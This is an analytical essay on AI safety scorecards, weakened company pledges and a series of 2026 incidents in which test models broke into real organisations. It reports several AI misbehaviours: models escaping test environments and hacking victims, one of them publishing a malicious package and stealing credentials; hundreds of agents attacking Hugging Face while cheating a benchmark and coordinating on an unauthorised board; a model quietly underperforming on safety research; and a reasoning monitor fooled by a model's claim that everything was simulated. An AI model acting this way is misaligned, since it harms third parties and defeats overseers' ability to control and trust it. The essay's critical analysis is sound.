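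Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by the most careful developer could let a less careful one take the lead. But the new clause can bind Anthropic only when it is clearly ahead, and Anthropic itself judges whether it is. Reviewers also warned that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. Suppose four developers each agree to keep strict safeguards unless a rival releases a dangerous system without them. A fifth developer that has promised nothing could free all four from their promises by releasing such a system. DeepSeek and Mistral, for example, have published no framework.

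In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if leading companies in several countries, including China, did so together under terms that others could verify. A joint pause would address the objection to pausing alone. But neither company committed to move first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

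Nobody knows whether any of the companies would have paused under the old wording, so the rewrites do not show that they became more reckless. A company that replaces a promise it would not have kept gives the public a more accurate picture of what it will do. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in comments published by the Future of Life Institute that companies are now planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

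Grading did not prevent the retreat. Anthropic kept its C+ and first place in the edition that criticised it. The four companies that weakened their pledges still received the four highest grades for their safety frameworks, from B- for Anthropic to C- for Meta, because the other five had thinner frameworks or none. A company that drops a promise loses little in a ranking if its rivals have dropped theirs or never made one. The July 2026 edition recommends that Anthropic reverse the change.

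### When a poor rating leads to repair

Ratings have brought real improvement in another field. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. Many firms received their first rating because KLD had greatly expanded its coverage, not because of anything they had done. Chatterji and Toffel compared several hundred firms' toxic emissions before and after the expansion, using a method similar to difference-in-differences.

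Firms that received poor ratings later improved their emissions more than other firms did. The difference came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms with cheap improvements available. The emissions figures came from reports that American plants must file with the government. Firms prepare these reports themselves, but a more polished environmental policy does not reduce the emissions they have to report.

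Some of these conditions hold for AI companies. Many improvements are easy to make, at least on paper. OpenAI was the only company with a published whistleblowing policy in summer 2025, and by 2026 Anthropic had one too. Regulation is also tightening, with new laws in California, New York and Illinois and the European Union's AI Act. But no law requires companies to report a standard measure of how often their models deceive users or help attackers, as plants must report emissions. Pressure from investors and customers is also less certain, because few people choose a chatbot by its safety grade.

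Chatterji and Toffel's result suggests that the AI companies with the worst grades should improve most. The Transparency Index partly fits this pattern. Amazon rose from 12 points in 2023, the lowest score that year, to 39 by 2025, and AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 66. Among the companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top to the bottom. Extreme scores tend to move towards the middle anyway, so some of this would probably have happened without any pressure.

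The AI Safety Index does not fit this pattern. Of the three companies with the lowest grades in 2024, Meta improved, while xAI and Z.ai ended lower. If grading mainly encourages easy improvements, we would expect this difference, since a company can gain transparency points by publishing information it already has. But three companies are too few to settle the question.

Audits could make the published documents better evidence of what companies do. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its law, which includes following their own safety frameworks. Anthropic has separately promised an outside review about once a year, covering whether it followed its procedures but not whether they worked. An auditor can hold a company only to the promises still in its framework, so weaker pledges will also make audits easier to pass.

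## AI failures that users could not see, July to December 2026

Scorecards can grade only what AI companies publish and what others find out about them. In the summer of 2026, several faults came to light that neither users nor graders could have seen. AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, and customers using the released versions for ordinary work had no reason to lower their ratings.

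### How the break-ins came out

Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer on an invented network and retrieve hidden data. The network should normally have no connection to the real internet.

The first break-in became public because the victim noticed it. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had got into part of its production systems. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

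*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic then began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by 24 July. It contacted the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and the earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

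All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside firm, where a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open. Irregular says it told every affected developer in late July. On 5 August Meta confirmed that one of its models had also hacked a company, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Unnamed sources had told Mann that the model changed the victim's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

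Google's Gemini model broke into three organisations' systems in May, but this was not in the news until The Wall Street Journal reported it on 18 September, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google then confirmed the break-ins, one of which involved guessing passwords, and said the model had stopped each time it identified the target as real.

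| Developer | When the break-in happened | Who found it | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, the victim | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI named its own models on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, in a search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic on 30 July |
| Anthropic, British government test | Before August | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | The institute on 4 August |
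| Meta | Before August | Probably Irregular | The Information, a news site, and Meta in early August |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, while preparing records for an outside review | Anthropic on 9 September |
| Google | May | Probably Irregular | The Wall Street Journal on 18 September |

Much of this followed from one victim, Hugging Face, noticing an intruder. Its announcement led to OpenAI's, which led Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic found a misconfiguration that neither it nor Irregular had known about, and Irregular could then warn the other developers. If Hugging Face had missed the intruder, Google might still not know what its model did in May.

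The companies also differed in how long they stayed silent after learning of an incident. Anthropic published six days after identifying its first three incidents, while Google had known about its own for about seven weeks when the newspaper reported it. In November, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Customers could not have noticed this either.

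### Anthropic changes its explanation

In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that there was no internet access, and Claude's written reasoning described the real systems it reached as part of a simulation. The newest of the three models stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, which Anthropic gave as one reason for "cautious optimism".

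The most serious incident for alignment involved Claude Mythos 5. A document in the exercise included instructions for the invented company's developers to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Claude set out to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to find money for a phone number to register one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get into the company's other systems.

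In September Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew much of the July explanation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the exercise and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs without the earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards carrying on, and that the company had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

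The July example was also less encouraging than it looked. When the researchers reran the newest model from points during its attack, it usually kept going, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

The British government's test is harder to blame on a faulty set-up, because the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). This rate is not comparable with the one from Anthropic's own search, which covered many different exercises.

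Some observers had suspected that the July disclosure was an advertisement. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting of a higher count than OpenAI's. The September assessment is hard to read that way because it gave up the most flattering parts of the earlier account and added a fourth incident. By then Anthropic had also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate, so it had reason to correct the record before an outsider did.

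The account of OpenAI's incident changed even more under outside review. Earlier accounts described one or two agents attacking Hugging Face. METR found that roughly 700 had done so over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI published its own report alongside METR's on 26 August.

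### Whether the fault became rarer

A developer can prevent such break-ins by sealing the test environment or by training models to stop when they reach a real system. Anthropic says it has done some of both. It says it has hardened its test environments, increased monitoring, and set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Irregular says it has fixed all known problems, and the UK institute no longer allows internet access by default. These changes probably matter more than any statement of regret, but outsiders cannot verify most of them.

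Anthropic did publish a measure of its models' behavior, based on a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful act about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This suggests a substantive but far from complete fix, since a model that attacks strangers' computers in about three of ten tests is still unsafe to run on an open connection.

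Anthropic built the test and trained the models, so the result is not independent. The newer models attacked only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might behave better on the real internet, or they might conclude that it is simulated too, as Mythos 5 had. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, though it thinks additional alignment training has reduced it.

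Its monitors had a related weakness. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but a new kind that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any of this because they had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but a model could improve on this exercise and still show the fault in others. METR's investigation should provide a better check. Its initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended, and METR had apparently not published its findings by early December.

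### Resignation, a boycott call and subpoenas

According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On 9 September Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott. Three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for AI companies to slow down. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported it and the White House pushed back.

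Some of the pressure had started inside the companies, among people who, unlike customers, work where the faults occur. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development.

The public was also uneasy. In October, AP-NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The poll can't show how much of that unease came from the break-ins, since people were also hearing warnings about jobs and extinction.

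The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

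Anthropic and OpenAI had also published the most about their own models' break-ins. If the agency chose them for that reason, the subpoenas penalized disclosure, which can make a firm with a dangerous product better off staying silent. But the investigation began in the summer, before the public knew about Google's break-ins, and the agency says that people at other AI companies have received demands for testimony. Anthropic and OpenAI may simply be the first companies whose names became public.

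Politicians and the press gave some credit for openness. Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) wrote to Meta that the senator appreciated its sharing of preliminary findings, then raised concerns about the risks of using unreleased models. Google's silence earned it a worse headline in TechSpot. *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) reported that Google had kept the matter quiet for months and that none of the AI companies had publicly apologised.

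Customers may have blamed the whole industry. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, said in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the events had eroded trust in the most advanced models generally, and that businesses were giving security more weight when choosing suppliers. Toy buyers reacted similarly in 2007, when firms without recalls also lost sales. A developer that keeps its own break-in secret still bears part of that loss, so secrecy protects it less than it might expect.

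Sales figures show no clear evidence that customers punished the companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Even if revenue has levelled off, competition from Anthropic and Google could be the cause. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, after it or others had disclosed five sets of break-ins. There is no clear sign that Marcus's call reduced anyone's usage, whereas the protest over the Pentagon contract showed up in download charts within a day.

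### A six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

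Anthropic had by then weakened its pledge to pause when its safeguards fell behind, yet this delay closely resembled what the old pledge described. The company has also paused model launches, and after training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and that capabilities are improving so fast that safety work needs time to catch up. But Amodei calls stopping altogether "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose its benefits. On this account, giving up six weeks is a real sacrifice, since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

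Amodei also expects rivals to copy good practice. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. This is a reputation system aimed at job candidates, who are better judges than most customers but who, until they join, also see mainly what a company chooses to publish.

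The delay looks much smaller when measured by its effect on dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its other research.

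The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic applied it to every new model as AI took over more of the research, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants governments to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these estimates are very uncertain.

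Amodei and Lifland can both be right about the six weeks. Anthropic may lose customers and part of its lead by releasing a model late, yet the delay may barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland's estimate also leaves out the reasons Amodei gave. If Anthropic uses the time to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay will be worthwhile even if it slows progress by only two days. Nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it is doing so.

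One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time refining them anyway, which would make the delay part of its normal cycle. Another replied that any deception would become a scandal after such a public statement, and that someone inside would expose it. A third said Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a sacrifice if true.

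Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below their $83 issue price the week before, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, but the rise came before anyone could know whether the delay had improved security.

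Reputation may have played a part even though there was no incident. In September, Amodei had called on the whole industry to slow down, so starting a larger training run on schedule in November would have invited accusations of hypocrisy. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already complained that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's share sale.

### Assessors inside the companies

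Outside assessors with enough access could settle the question about the delay by checking when pretraining runs start, what the computers do in the meantime, and whether researchers keep to the 14-day wait. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outsiders more access in the autumn.

METR's earlier arrangement with Anthropic was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions, but readers know this only because METR published the terms.

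Anthropic announced new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | METR's review of Anthropic's August report | Anthropic from October | OpenAI from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Three METR reviewers | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | The internal risk report | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
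| Publication | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic cannot veto it | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Any part | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |

Anthropic's terms give METR more freedom to follow up on unexpected findings. An assessor with an employee's access can read an internal discussion of an unannounced break-in that an assessor with an agreed scope may never learn about. OpenAI has more assessors, so one may catch what another misses. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could be broad, depending on who decides what is confidential. Anthropic's other evaluators still get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

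Both arrangements are voluntary, so either company could presumably let its own lapse. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Karpf had rejected that comparison in September because the threat of government penalties backs bank examiners. If METR found that Anthropic had broken its 14-day rule, it could tell the public but could not fine the company or stop the training. The finding would matter only if customers, employees, investors or governments acted on it. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at all frontier AI companies and to let the government block training runs that pose an unacceptable risk.

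Assessors also need the companies' cooperation, which could make them reluctant to publish embarrassing findings. METR's record so far is reassuring. In August it reported that OpenAI's break-in had involved hundreds of agents, and in November OpenAI still chose it as one of its four assessors.
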